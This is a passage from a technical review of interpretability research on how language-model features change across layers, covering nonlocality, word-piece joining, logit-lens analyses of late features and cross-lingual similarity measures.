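The clearest layer-by-layer measure is feature nonlocality, the entropy of a feature's dependence on earlier positions. Lin and colleagues measured it on Wikipedia text at all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, using a 64-token window. Average nonlocality rose through the first half of the model and levelled off at around layers 13 to 16.

Other Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters show the same shape. In the three largest, repeating the measurement on school mathematics and Python code gave nearly the same curve, slightly higher for mathematics and slightly lower for code. The average for a layer is therefore much more stable across kinds of text than the ranking of individual features, which changed a good deal between corpora in Llama-3-8B.

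The levelling-off could come from the window, since the entropy over 64 tokens can't exceed 6 bits. To check this, Lin and colleagues lengthened the window from a few tokens to a few thousand on a single document. In both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, nonlocality rose at first and then settled well below the maximum. This suggests that the plateau is a property of the models, though one document is limited evidence.

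It is harder to say how much of the rise the model had to learn. Lin and colleagues also computed the nonlocality of the whole residual stream, and the features broadly followed it. Any network that keeps mixing information between positions would show some rise. Suppose a network has learned nothing, and each layer only replaces the state at every position with 80% of itself and 20% of its left-hand neighbour. A position's nonlocality is then 0.3 bits after one layer, 1.5 after five and 2.4 after twenty. This curve also climbs quickly and then flattens, even though the network contains no concepts.

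Real attention is far more selective than in this example, so the example doesn't fully explain the measured curve. But it does show that the rise alone is weak evidence of abstraction. Measuring nonlocality in models with random weights, like those Heap and colleagues used to test automatic descriptions, would show how much of the nonlocality comes from training. Lin and colleagues call the trend suggestive but not conclusive evidence that later layers process more semantic information.

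### Joining word pieces, and what comes after

Attention in the first layer can already reach every earlier token, but those positions hold little information at first, which is probably why the rise in abstraction takes half the model. If position 40 attends to position 10 in the first layer, it gets little more than the identity of the token there. Ten layers later, position 10 holds information about its own sentence, and position 40 can use that. A feature that depends on what several sentences mean can form only after the model has computed the relevant information at earlier positions.

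The best-understood part of this process is how the model joins word pieces. A tokenizer may split "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", none of which has the word's meaning. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, took the state at a word's last token and inserted it into a prompt to repeat the word. With states from layers 5 to 7 of the 32-layer Llama2-7B, the model wrote out the whole word 64% of the time, although it had never received such a vector as input. For about 23% of the words, the model failed with the states from every layer.

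Kaplan and colleagues also found two steps behind this, one in attention and one in the MLPs. In layers 1 and 2, the last token of a multi-token word attends to the word's earlier tokens more than a single-token word attends to the tokens before it, and in later layers it attends to them less. For 85% of words, the whole word could be decoded from the output of some MLP before it could be decoded from the hidden state.

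Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, separated the two steps with an intervention. They split ordinary single-token words in two and compared the model's late-layer state on the last piece with its state on the intact word. Llama2-7B recovers "poor" well from "po" and "or", but recovers "error" badly from "err" and "or". The last piece is the same in both, so any difference between the model's states there must come through attention. They then copied only the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) from the successful run into the failed one. Across 6,409 such pairs, this closed 53% of the gap to the successful word.

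When the two words shared their first piece instead, as "folder" and "food" do, copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, and copying the MLP output of the same layer closed 53%. So attention carries the earlier piece forward, and the MLP combines it with the current one. Attention in early layers matters more for split words than for ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". On the same measure, copying the attention output closed 51% of the gap for split words and 6% for ordinary pairs.

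*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) supports this using only model weights. It finds that first-layer attention favours tokens that are both related and close together, which is needed to join the tokens of a word.

The process is short. In Llama2-7B, the state after layer 2 was enough to close 80% of the gap for words split into two pieces, and the state after layer 6 was enough for words split into six. Busigin and Pinter found the same division between layers in all 12 models they tested, from eight families. Models with rotary position encoding, the usual choice today, needed one to five layers, while models with older learned position embeddings needed five to ten. These results cover only words that the tokenizer can also represent as a single token, because the method compares the split word with the intact one. Rare names and technical terms may take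 more layers.

Word joining can therefore account for only the first part of the rise in nonlocality. A feature that depends equally on six word pieces has a nonlocality of only 2.6 bits, and word joining ends long before the middle of the model. The resulting features are also not very abstract. A feature for "unhappiness" depends on three tokens but still responds to one particular string, so it is as token-bound as a feature for "Robert". The rest of the rise must come from wider context, and we have learned much less from sparse dictionaries about how models assemble that.

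### Do middle features generalise over wording?

One test is whether token-bound features become rarer. Liu and Deng compared encoder vectors with token embeddings at every layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, features that matched a coherent group of tokens were very common in the first layers, but they made up less than 1% by layer 11 of 32 and remained negligible after that. In Gemma-2 the share also fell from the first layers to the middle, although the comparison can't separate a feature's input from its output in that model.

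The fall in Llama is steep enough that small changes in the thresholds don't matter much. But it probably overstates how quickly token-bound features disappear, because of representational drift. A feature in layer 15 that fires only on "Robert" would fail the test if the model no longer represented the token's identity along the direction of its embedding. Counting the tokens that each feature fires on in each layer would avoid this problem.

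Another approach is to check whether different texts on the same subject share features. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) wanted to detect requests outside the subject a chatbot is meant to handle. For each text and each layer of Gemma-2-2B, they averaged each feature's activation over the tokens, removed features active on almost everything, and kept the strongest few, usually ten. They took pairs of texts from the same domain and computed their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features the two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. If two texts have ten features each and four in common, their similarity is 4/16, or 0.25.

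The average similarity was low in the early layers, highest around the middle and lower again towards the end. The pattern was similar for different numbers of features, and it fits the usual account well. Two articles about the same sport contain many different words, so features tied to single words would differ between them, while a feature for the sport would appear in both.

Averaging over tokens, however, favours features that stay active throughout a text. Over 100 tokens, a feature with an activation of 2 on every token averages 2, while one that reaches 50 on a single token and is inactive elsewhere averages 0.5. Texts in one dataset also often share a format or tone, which could explain the overlap. High overlap within a domain is informative only if the overlap between domains is lower. Shaheen and Mendelson acknowledge that the similarity curve doesn't show whether the shared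 features are specific to the domain.

Shaheen and Mendelson's detection results partly address that last concern. Using only the features seen in a domain at single layers, they could distinguish texts inside the domain from texts outside it with an AUROC of 0.84, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With pairs of features from neighbouring layers, the AUROC was 0.92. The features therefore do carry information about the subject, but at a coarse level. On a dataset with 150 narrow kinds of request, performance with the 2B model dropped sharply, which they attribute to different requests activating the same broad features.

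Neither approach directly tests whether features generalise. That would require a paraphrase test on a random sample of features at every layer, and none of the profiles here comes from such a test. The nonlocality curve can't replace it, because within a single layer, features with higher nonlocality are only slightly more robust to paraphrase.

### Why descriptions get worse halfway through Gemma 2

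If features become more abstract, they might also become harder to describe. He and colleagues tested SAEExplainer, a language model they had trained to turn a feature's decoder direction into a description, at layers 4, 12, 20, 29 and 37 of Gemma-2-9B, or roughly 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of its depth. They used three scores. Generative accuracy counts a sentence as a success if it activates the feature to at least half its known maximum. The *input score* here is the share of features for which texts that should activate the feature do so more than neutral texts. The *output score* is the share of features whose descriptions pass the steering test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues.

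All three scores were highest at 30% depth and dropped at 50%. The input score then recovered to above 80%, while the output score kept falling and was lowest at 90% depth. Gemma-2-27B, tested at three layers, had a larger drop at the middle one.

He and colleagues suggest that features in intermediate layers are inherently harder to put into words. But the drop could also come from a weakness of SAEExplainer, which learned from Neuronpedia's descriptions and would inherit their faults. Their comparison with other sources of descriptions helps here. It covers two layers of each model, and the generative accuracies were:

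| Source of description | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | Gemma-2-27B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-27B, layer 22 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuronpedia default | 21% | 28% | 38% | 16% | 34% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 49% | 44% | 19% | 56% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 35% | 19% | 54% | 47% |
| SAEExplainer | 46% | 55% | 54% | 27% | 58% | 52% |

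Layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and layer 22 of Gemma-2-27B are both just short of halfway through their models. Every source of descriptions did worse at these layers than at the other layer tested in the same model. This includes Claude and GPT-5, which write descriptions from example texts without access to the decoder direction, so a weak explainer is not the main cause.

Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern. Every source had higher generative accuracy at layer 15, which is also close to halfway, than at layer 25. Input scores rose from layer 15 to layer 25, however, so which layer is harder depends on the measure. Difficulty in the middle layers is therefore not a general property of language models.

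Harder concepts could explain the drop in Gemma. The test sentences are short, and a feature that needs a whole passage would not fire on one sentence even if the description were perfect. But nonlocality stays high after the middle of the model, so features at 70% depth should have the same problem, and the input score recovers there. The low point at 10% also fits this explanation poorly. Layer 4 should have the most token-bound features, which should be the easiest to describe and trigger, but SAEExplainer did better at layer 12.

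The drop in description scores could also come from poorer dictionaries in the middle layers. If those layers hold more distinct concepts than the dictionary has room for, some features will blend several concepts and no short description will fit them. Dictionary size alone is probably not the cause, since Gemma-2-27B showed a larger drop than the 9B model even though its dictionary had eight times as many features. But a dictionary can be poor for other reasons, and comparing the reconstruction error at each layer with the description scores would help test this. The drop shows that features halfway through Gemma 2 are hard to describe, but it is only weak evidence that they are abstract.

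### Features that people call higher-level

Studies that label features by level of abstraction at several depths disagree. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) made word clouds from automatic descriptions of features at layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 of a model that handles both images and text. For images, the common words went from "fluffy" and "vehicle" at layer 5 to scenes such as "airport" and "stadium" at layer 10, and the concepts were most abstract at layer 20. This supports a rise in abstraction, but not a peak in the middle layers. The change was less clear for text, because words like "assistant" and "helpful" were already prominent at layer 5. Automatic descriptions also tend to be too broad, and so do word clouds made from them.

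*The Grounding Gap* (2026) uses activations instead. At each of Gemma-3-4B's 34 layers, it counts the SAE features that respond to at least one noun in its dataset, and the subset with at least five activations from a single category of nouns. The subset grew slightly after layer 15, then stayed constant until it jumped in the last layer. The full set, most of which responded to only one noun, grew from about 1,500 features at layer 17 to 3,500 at layer 24. Category-level features therefore became a smaller share of the total as features for particular nouns multiplied. However, these counts partly concern the word the model is about to write, so they may reflect what the features do to the output more than what they respond to.

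*ScopeSAE* (2026) finds token-level and syntactic features more often in middle and deep layers than in shallow ones, though its method selects layers by their effect on the prediction. Such disagreements between studies are hard to resolve because each study defines the levels differently. *The Grounding Gap* counts a feature that responds to five kinds of bird as category-level, but that feature could be recognising five words, using no more context than a feature for one of them.

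## Do late layers return to individual tokens?

Late features mostly don't go back to firing on individual tokens. Average nonlocality levels off around the middle of the model and does not fall again, so late features still depend on a wide stretch of text. Features for single words don't come back either. In GPT-2 small, Cho and colleagues found 91% of the 364 single-word features in layer 0, with only about 33 in the other eleven layers combined. The pattern is weaker in the Gemma models, where such features are in layers 0 to 4.

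*ScopeSAE* is a partial exception. It picks the most relevant layer for each token, and for features it labels token-level or syntactic, 40.1% of the picks fell in layers 9 to 11. But it picks only from layers 3 to 11, so an even spread would already put 33% in those last three layers. This range also excludes the first layers, where single-word features are most common. The method probably also favours late layers, because it measures relevance by next-token prediction.

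If late layers do return to tokens, then, the change must be on the output side, in what their features do to the prediction.

### Why the output side should become narrower

Training scores the model only on the probability it gives to each next token. In a middle layer, the state at one position can help predict the next token, and attention in later layers can also carry information from it to later positions, where it helps predict tokens further on. After the last layer, there is no more attention to move that information, so the state can only help predict the next token. A feature for sarcasm, for example, can be useful in layer 15 whatever the next word is, but in the final state it matters only if it changes the scores of particular words.

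However, this argument applies to the final state as a whole, and a state can favour one token even if none of its features does. Suppose one feature adds 3 to the logit of every city, another adds 3 to every word connected with France, and a third adds 2 to every token beginning with P. "Paris" then gets 8, "Lyon" 6 and "Prague" 5. If these are the only candidates, the softmax gives "Paris" a probability of 84%. So we can't tell from the architecture whether individual late features are token-bound.

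### Neurons that write out words

The idea that late layers return to tokens comes largely from work by Anthropic researchers in 2022. They studied individual neurons, the units inside an MLP, in models with a modified activation function that made neurons easier to interpret. Many early neurons assembled words from pieces. One fired on the "ing" that completes "Trending", for example. Middle neurons often responded to more abstract things, such as numbers that count people. Late neurons broke words back into pieces. One in the last layer fired on "st" and made "rag" more likely, which helps the model write "stragglers" one piece at a time.

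The researchers called this picture very preliminary, and they based it on browsing neurons rather than counting them. The "st" neuron fires on only one token and promotes only one. If most late features were like it, nonlocality would fall towards the end of the model.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared each neuron's output direction with the unembedding vector of every token and looked at the distribution of the similarities. If a neuron affects a few tokens strongly and the rest hardly at all, the distribution has long tails, or high *kurtosis*. Its *skew* shows whether the neuron raises or lowers the logits of those few tokens. One neuron, for instance, raised the logits of the whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years, and left those of other tokens nearly unchanged.

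In five copies of GPT-2 medium trained from different random starting weights, such *prediction neurons* became steadily more common after the halfway point. At the very end, *suppression neurons*, which lower the probability of a group of tokens, became much more common instead. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, which could have produced this pattern artificially. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and got largely the same results. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) also places both kinds of neuron in the last layers of OLMo-7B.

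One suppression neuron, which lowers the scores of tokens that are years, fires far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model combines many neurons for the same group of tokens, each with partly independent errors, and that the suppression neurons keep the prediction from becoming too confident. A late neuron can therefore fire more often before tokens that it makes less likely, and a list of the tokens it promotes most would not show this.

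### How many sparse features promote particular tokens?

Liu and Deng tested whether each SAE feature's decoder direction promotes a coherent group of tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share that did was close to zero in the first layers and rose steadily to more than 50% in the last.

The exact percentage depends on thresholds, which were set at the median values for layer 20. Moving them to the 25th or 75th percentile left the ranking of the layers almost unchanged. The steady rise across layers is less certain than the final figure, because the test uses the logit lens, which leaves out a feature's effects through later layers. Less is left out as fewer layers remain, so the share would rise somewhat even if features did the same job at every depth. In the last layer, where the lens leaves out only the details of the final normalisation, about half of the features promote a coherent group of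 tokens. Some of the others may still be fairly narrow, since a feature promoting "Paris", "Rome" and "Madrid" could fail the requirement of similar spelling.

Deleting features and running the rest of the model avoids part of this problem. Cho and colleagues deleted single-token features in Gemma-2-2B and measured the change in the logit of each feature's token. With one set of SAEs, deletions in the last quarter of the layers lowered the logit 13 times as much, on average, as deletions in the first quarter. With another set, they lowered it 30 times as much. In Gemma-3-1B, late deletions lowered it only 3 to 4 times as much as early ones.

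The experiment used features whose decoder direction lies close to a token's embedding. Gemma-2 uses the same vector for a token's embedding and unembedding, so in late layers this rule picks out features that promote a token, whether or not they fire mainly on it. The result is therefore evidence about the features' outputs, even though they are called "single-token" features.

Deleting early features, by contrast, caused 4 to 16 times as much disruption in later layers as deleting late ones. This fits the idea that later computation builds on early features, but early features also have more layers after them. In a 26-layer model, a typical layer in the first quarter has seven to nine times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter. If the measure sums disruption over all later layers, that alone could explain much of the difference.

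### Features that are active much of the time

Sun and colleagues followed an unusual group of features, called *dense* features because they are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, through all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. In layers 0 to 4, many of them separate nouns, verbs and other content words from words like "the" and "in". Dense features that track position in a sentence or paragraph are prominent before layer 10. In the middle layers, some dense features follow the current topic. In the last layers, most of those they could identify control the output.

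The share of dense features hardly changes from layer 5 to layer 23, then rises in the last two layers. To see whether the directions change too, Sun and colleagues compared the subspaces that the dense features span in different layers. Layers 0 to 4 have similar subspaces, and so do layers 10 to 22, but the last few layers differ from both groups. The output signals at the end are therefore mostly new.

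Two kinds of feature account for most of the dense features in the final layer. One kind, about 20% of them, makes tokens that begin with a particular letter more or less likely. The feature for R has a very broad input, since it is active on 16% of all tokens, but its output is tied to that letter. Of the 100 tokens it affects most, 98 begin with R.

Another 40% are partly aligned with directions that the unembedding matrix almost ignores. The threshold for this group is low, since Sun and colleagues require such directions to make up only a fifth of a feature's encoder vector, by their measure. A feature that writes in these directions can still affect the prediction, because the final normalisation divides the whole stream by its size. Suppose one token leads its only rival by 5 logits, which gives it a probability of 99.3%. If a feature writes enough in an ignored direction to make the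 stream 5/3 as long, the gap shrinks to 3 logits and the probability to 95.3%. When Sun and colleagues deleted one pair of these features, the model's predictions became more certain, and the effect was much smaller when they held the normalisation fixed. This pair therefore affects the output without being tied to any token, though deleting some other features in the group had almost no effect.

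The typical late feature could behave quite differently from the dense ones. If 21 letter features make up a fifth of the dense features in the last layer, only about 105 of the dictionary's 16,384 features are dense. Sun and colleagues also explained less than half of the dense features they found, and they studied the layers of only one model.

### Features that fire before a noun

*The Grounding Gap* comes closer to examining ordinary features. As the previous section described, the number of Gemma-3-4B features that respond to at least one noun in its dataset rises from about 1,500 at layer 17 to 3,500 at layer 24, then stays level. This result is relevant here because of how the study counted the features.

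For each of 425 nouns, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote ten riddle-like sentences ending in the noun. One sentence for "surprise" describes friends who seem to have forgotten your birthday and then jump out of the dark, so they must have planned a surprise. The researchers removed the noun and recorded which features were active on the last remaining token, here "a". They counted a feature for a noun if its median activation over the ten sentences was above zero, so it had to be active in about half of them or more.

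A feature that passes this test fires before the noun appears, so it cannot be recognising the noun itself. It must depend on the context or on the current token, which is often just "a" or "the". The growth between layers 17 and 24 therefore fits a model that works out the next word from the situation. It also suggests that this process starts halfway through the model and is mostly complete at about 70% of its depth, well before the last layers.

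But the count doesn't show that these features promote the noun. If all ten sentences for "surprise" involve parties, a feature for parties would also be counted. The researchers say that features counted for just one noun may be very specific to it or may have fired at random. Applying the logit lens to each feature's decoder direction would show how many of the 3,500 raise the logit of the noun they were counted for.

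### Two features for "Paris"

Consider a late feature that fires at the end of each of these unfinished sentences:

- "The capital of France is"
- "She took the Eurostar from London to"
- "The Louvre is a museum in"

It fires on "is", "to" and "in", three words that have nothing to do with Paris and that usually lead to something else. To explain why it fires, we need the earlier words. But its decoder direction has one simple effect, which is to raise the score of "Paris". The feature is contextual in its input and token-bound in its output. An early feature that fires on the word "Paris" is close to the opposite:

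| | Early "Paris" feature | Late "Paris" feature |
|---|---|---|
| Where it fires | On "Paris" itself | One token before "Paris" is likely |
| What it depends on | Mainly the current token | The context that makes "Paris" likely |
| What it does | Provides information that later layers can use in many ways | Raises the score of "Paris" |

A short description might call both of them "references to Paris". The position where they fire tells them apart.

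The late feature's input is abstract by the definition used so far, since the feature fires for a situation even when the wording changes. But the situations it fires for may have only the next word in common. The phrase "plaster of" is a good test. If the feature also fires there, it represents the word "Paris" and not the city. A feature for the city should fire on "the French capital", even where the next word is "has", and should not fire on "plaster of".

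Results from Arad and colleagues suggest that the late Paris feature is fairly typical. They tested 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B. In the first half of both models, the tokens that activate a feature tend to be the ones the logit lens gives for it. In the last third, the two sets of tokens barely overlap, and amplifying a feature raises the probability of its logit-lens tokens. In between, the overlap is low and amplifying a feature has little effect on those tokens.

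A late feature with low overlap may not need much context, since it could fire on one fixed word and promote another, as the "st" neuron does. The evidence that late features use context is nonlocality, which Lin and colleagues measured on SAEs for the same 2B model. Neither study measured both overlap and nonlocality on the same features. Doing so would show how many late features depend on broad context but promote a narrow set of tokens.

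### Checking with the logit lens

To check the output side of the late Paris feature, one first multiplies its decoder direction $d$ by the unembedding matrix. If $f$ is the feature's activation, $w_t$ the unembedding vector of token $t$, and $s$ the size by which the final normalisation divides the stream, the feature's direct contribution to the logit of $t$ is roughly

$$\Delta_t \approx \frac{f}{s}\,(w_t \cdot d).$$

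With an activation of 60, a size of 20 and a dot product of 1, the feature adds 3 to the logit of "Paris". That multiplies the odds of "Paris" against any token whose logit the feature doesn't change by $e^3$, or about 20. Every direction has some top token, so the next step is to check whether "Paris" and its variants stand out from the rest of the vocabulary. The bottom of the list matters too, because a feature that suppresses "Paris" would have it there.

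If the calculation is right, deleting the feature in the three sentences above should lower the score of "Paris" by about the predicted amount, and by more than deleting another feature of similar strength would.

In earlier layers, the logit lens can mislead in opposite ways. Liu and Deng found that many features in Gemma-2's first layers seem to promote a coherent group of tokens, with fewer in the middle layers and more again at the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same test showed almost none in the first layers. Gemma-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so a feature that represents the word the model has just read looks as if it predicts that word. Llama has separate matrices, so the same kind of feature looks as if it promotes nothing in particular.

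The "primary" feature described earlier, which makes the model write "school", is an example from Gemma-2. *Query Lens* extends the logit lens to include effects that pass through later parts of the model, and finds coherent groups of tokens for some features that are uninterpretable with the ordinary version. So a feature with no clear tokens in an early or middle layer may still have a specific effect on the output.

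### Are late layers a worse place to look for meaning?

Late features can still help us understand a model, even though many of them mainly make a particular word more likely, because their inputs are no harder to describe than those of earlier features. In tests by He and colleagues on Gemma-2-9B, the input score held up in late layers and only the output score kept falling. That fall is surprising if late features have simple effects on the output.

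This is likely because their explainer learned from Neuronpedia's descriptions of the texts that activate each feature. Such a description often gives a good idea of an early feature's output too, but the late Paris feature might be described as "text about travel in France", and a judge looking for that in the steered text would find only the word "Paris". The steering test may also be harder to pass near the end of a model, where a feature has few layers left to act through.

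It helps to describe both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input-based and output-based descriptions of 100 Gemma Scope features by hand and found the two similar for 41% of them. For another 46%, combining the descriptions gave a broader or more accurate account than either alone. They didn't separate the features by depth, but the two descriptions should differ most for late features.

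Late layers are not clearly better for steering either. Arad and colleagues compared layers 20 and 31 of the 42-layer instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B on AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. Without any selection, features from layer 31 scored higher on average, 0.387 against 0.293. When they kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1, layer 20 did better, 0.546 against 0.470.

Late features help show what leads a model to write a particular word, but they are a poor choice for studying a concept that the model can use whatever it writes next, unless they pass a further test. Lin and colleagues point out that steering with a feature can make a model reconsider its answer either because the feature represents uncertainty or because it raises the probability of "Wait". One can test which explanation is right by keeping the context that makes the model uncertain and changing what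 it writes next, for instance by asking it to reason in French or never to write "Wait". The feature should still fire if it represents uncertainty, but not if it only raises the probability of "Wait".

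## Do measurements that use no sparse autoencoder show the same profile?

Measurements made without sparse autoencoders mostly agree with the usual account of a model's first and last layers. The first layers hold information about the wording of the input, and the last few prepare a particular next word. But these measurements place the most abstract layers at different depths, and some show no single peak in abstraction.

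Measurements that don't use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) matter because an SAE's features depend on its width, sparsity penalty and training text as well as on the model. Heap and colleagues obtained easily described features even from random networks. A depth profile of SAE features could therefore partly reflect the SAEs themselves. All but one of the measurements below use the model's own states directly.

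### The same meaning in different languages

Translating a sentence changes nearly every token but keeps the meaning, so translations can be used to test abstraction. If a model's states for a sentence and its translation are similar, those states must represent something other than the words.

In *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024), Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues gave Llama-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters prompts that had one obvious next word. One prompt lists four French words with their Chinese translations and then gives "fleur", so the next token should be the Chinese word for "flower". They chose Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations. They applied the logit lens at the last position in every layer and compared the probabilities of the Chinese word and its English translation.

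In the first half of the layers, neither version had any noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word rose sharply, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the 70B model, which has 80 layers, this gives three phases:

- In layers 1 to 40, the distribution over next tokens has an entropy of about 14 bits, close to the 15 bits of a random choice from the vocabulary.
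- In layers 41 to 70, the entropy is 1 to 2 bits and English leads.
- In layers 71 to 80, Chinese leads.

Wendler and colleagues think Llama-2 works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because about 90% of the training text was English. They prefer this explanation to the idea that the model translates everything into English and back, since the states in the second phase still lie mostly outside the directions that stand for output tokens.

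This test concerns the output side, since the logit lens detects only the upcoming word. The model may have represented the meaning of "fleur" long before layer 41, in directions the lens can't detect. The halfway point, where the answer becomes readable, is therefore only an upper limit on where the concept forms.

Comparing the states directly avoids this problem. Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs*, compared English sentences with their translations into 13 languages. Translations differ in length and word order, so there is no simple way to pair up their tokens. Instead, they compute the similarity of every token in one sentence to every token in the other, subtract the row and column averages, and add up the squares of what remains. If this total is $h_{12}$ between the two languages and $h_{11}$ and $h_{22}$ within each of them, the score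 over a set of sentences is

$$\text{SoftCKA} = \frac{\sum h_{12}}{\sqrt{\sum h_{11} \sum h_{22}}}.$$

Identical states would score 1. In ordinary models, the score rises smoothly towards the middle layers and declines in the final ones, which matches the usual account.

To save memory and time on long texts, many recent models replace most attention layers with recurrent ones, which keep a running summary of the text and can't look back at individual tokens. In four of these hybrid models, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the curve was jagged. Similarity between languages rose before each full-attention layer, and the most abrupt change came at the first one, which is layer 4 of 40 in the hybrid version of Granite 4.0 Micro. The hybrid was also less aligned than its ordinary counterpart for all 13 languages in the Granite pair and for 10 of 13 in the Qwen pair, though the two Qwen models also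 differ in size and age. *Qwen-Scope* includes SAEs for Qwen3.5 models, whose features may not follow a smooth profile either.

The tokenizer matters too. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) compares models whose tokenizers have the same vocabulary size but cover between two and 419 languages. Its score for a layer is the share of sentences that lie closer to their own translation than to any other sentence. For English and German, the score first reached 0.90 at these layers:

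| Languages covered by the tokenizer | First layer with a score of at least 0.90 |
|---|---|
| 419 | 13 |
| 20 | 12 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 2 | 10 |

The layers run from 0 to 15, so the choice of tokenizer moved this point by about a fifth of the model's depth. This is likely because a tokenizer with few German entries in its vocabulary splits German words into more pieces, which the early layers must first join. Alignment in these models also kept rising towards the later layers and fell only at the last one, so it peaked well past the middle.

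*Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) reports almost no change with depth. It compares models that each learned a single language, in 36 pairs of languages. Two such models have no directions in common, so the paper tests whether sentences that are similar in one model have translations that are similar in the other. The match was better than chance and about equally strong at every layer. This kind of match may not require much abstraction. Two English sentences about a river have French translations that both contain "rivière", so even a list of the words in each sentence would produce some match. The flat curve is therefore weak evidence against a peak, but it shows that a high similarity score can come from something simpler than shared concepts.

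Similarity also doesn't prove that a model uses the shared states. Intervention studies provide better evidence. *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers* (2026) summarises several in which researchers made a model's internal states for different languages more alike, by copying activations or steering, and performance across languages improved. But with too much alignment, the model may lose information specific to a language or culture.

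The exception mentioned above is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), which counts features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These features come from a transcoder, a sparse dictionary that learns to predict MLP outputs instead of reconstructing the residual stream, so the count is independent of SAEs but not of sparse dictionaries in general. For each paragraph and its translation, the researchers recorded which features fired anywhere in the text. They measured the overlap at each layer by Jaccard similarity, as Shaheen and Mendelson did, and compared it with the overlap for unrelated paragraphs.

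The overlap was low in the first and last layers and highest in between. It was also larger in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese. Those two languages use different scripts, so shared spellings can't explain the overlap.

### How many dimensions the states fill

Another approach is to study the shape of the states without considering what they mean. A coiled wire extends in three dimensions, but its *intrinsic dimension* is 1 because one number, the distance along the wire, is enough to locate any point on it. A crumpled sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of 2 because locating a point on it takes two numbers.

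We can estimate the intrinsic dimension of a cloud of points by counting neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, the number of points within a distance $r$ grows like $r^d$. If doubling the distance takes us from 10 neighbours to 20, the cloud is locally one-dimensional. If it takes us to 40, the dimension is 2, and if it takes us to 80, it is 3. We can also start from the distances. If a point's 32nd neighbour is $\mu$ times as far away as its 16th, then $\mu^d \approx 2$, so

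$$d \approx \frac{\ln 2}{\ln \mu}.$$

A ratio of 1.07 gives a dimension of about 10.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, applied a refined version of this estimate to five models with 32 layers and 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. They ran each model on short passages from three collections of text and compared the states at the last token. The states have 4,096 coordinates, but their intrinsic dimension was in the tens. In most of the models it had a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, but in OPT-6.7B the peak lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. The dimension stayed low in all layers when the text was shuffled, and an untrained model had no peak.

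Random noise also has a high dimension, so a high dimension alone doesn't show abstraction. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained small classifiers on the states at each layer. Starting around the beginning of the peak, the length of the passage became harder to recover. It also became harder to tell which words the passage contained, although this got easier again after the peak. On three tasks that depend on grammar or meaning (spotting two swapped words, a word that doesn't fit, and clauses in the wrong order), accuracy generally reached or came close to its maximum within the peak. In OPT, where the peak comes later, accuracy also levelled off later.

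After the peak, accuracy on the grammar and meaning tasks mostly stayed level. High dimension therefore seems to mark the depth where abstract information first becomes available, and later layers keep it.

Models that predicted text better tended to reach the peak at a shallower depth. The correlation between the start of the peak and the prediction error was 0.65, based on only five models and three collections of text. Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, also found that the first phase of abstraction took fewer layers as training went on within a single run. Results from older models may therefore overstate the depth at which abstraction occurs in newer ones.

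*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) calculates an entropy over the states of all the tokens in one prompt. The entropy is low when most of the states' total squared length lies along a few directions. In Pythia, it drops sharply in the middle layers, which Skean and colleagues interpret as the model filtering out detail. This doesn't conflict with the intrinsic dimension result, because intrinsic dimension compares the last tokens of many texts rather than the tokens within one.

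The drop in entropy probably has little to do with abstraction. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traces it to a single position, usually a marker for the beginning of the text, whose state vector becomes thousands of times longer than before. Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, and the first state vector has length 1,000 while the others have length 1. The first then supplies 1,000,000 of the total squared length of 1,000,099, so the entropy is close to zero whatever the other 99 contain. In Llama-3-8B, removing what the first layer's MLP adds at this position kept the entropy at about 0.5 instead of letting it fall to 0.02.

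Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found this pattern in models with 410 million to 120 billion parameters. They propose that models mix information between positions in the first 20% of their layers, do little mixing until about 85% of the way through, and then refine the output. The first boundary is hard to reconcile with nonlocality, which keeps rising until about halfway through Gemma-2-2B. Some attention heads must still be gathering context after the first fifth of that model.

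### Which layer's states are most useful?

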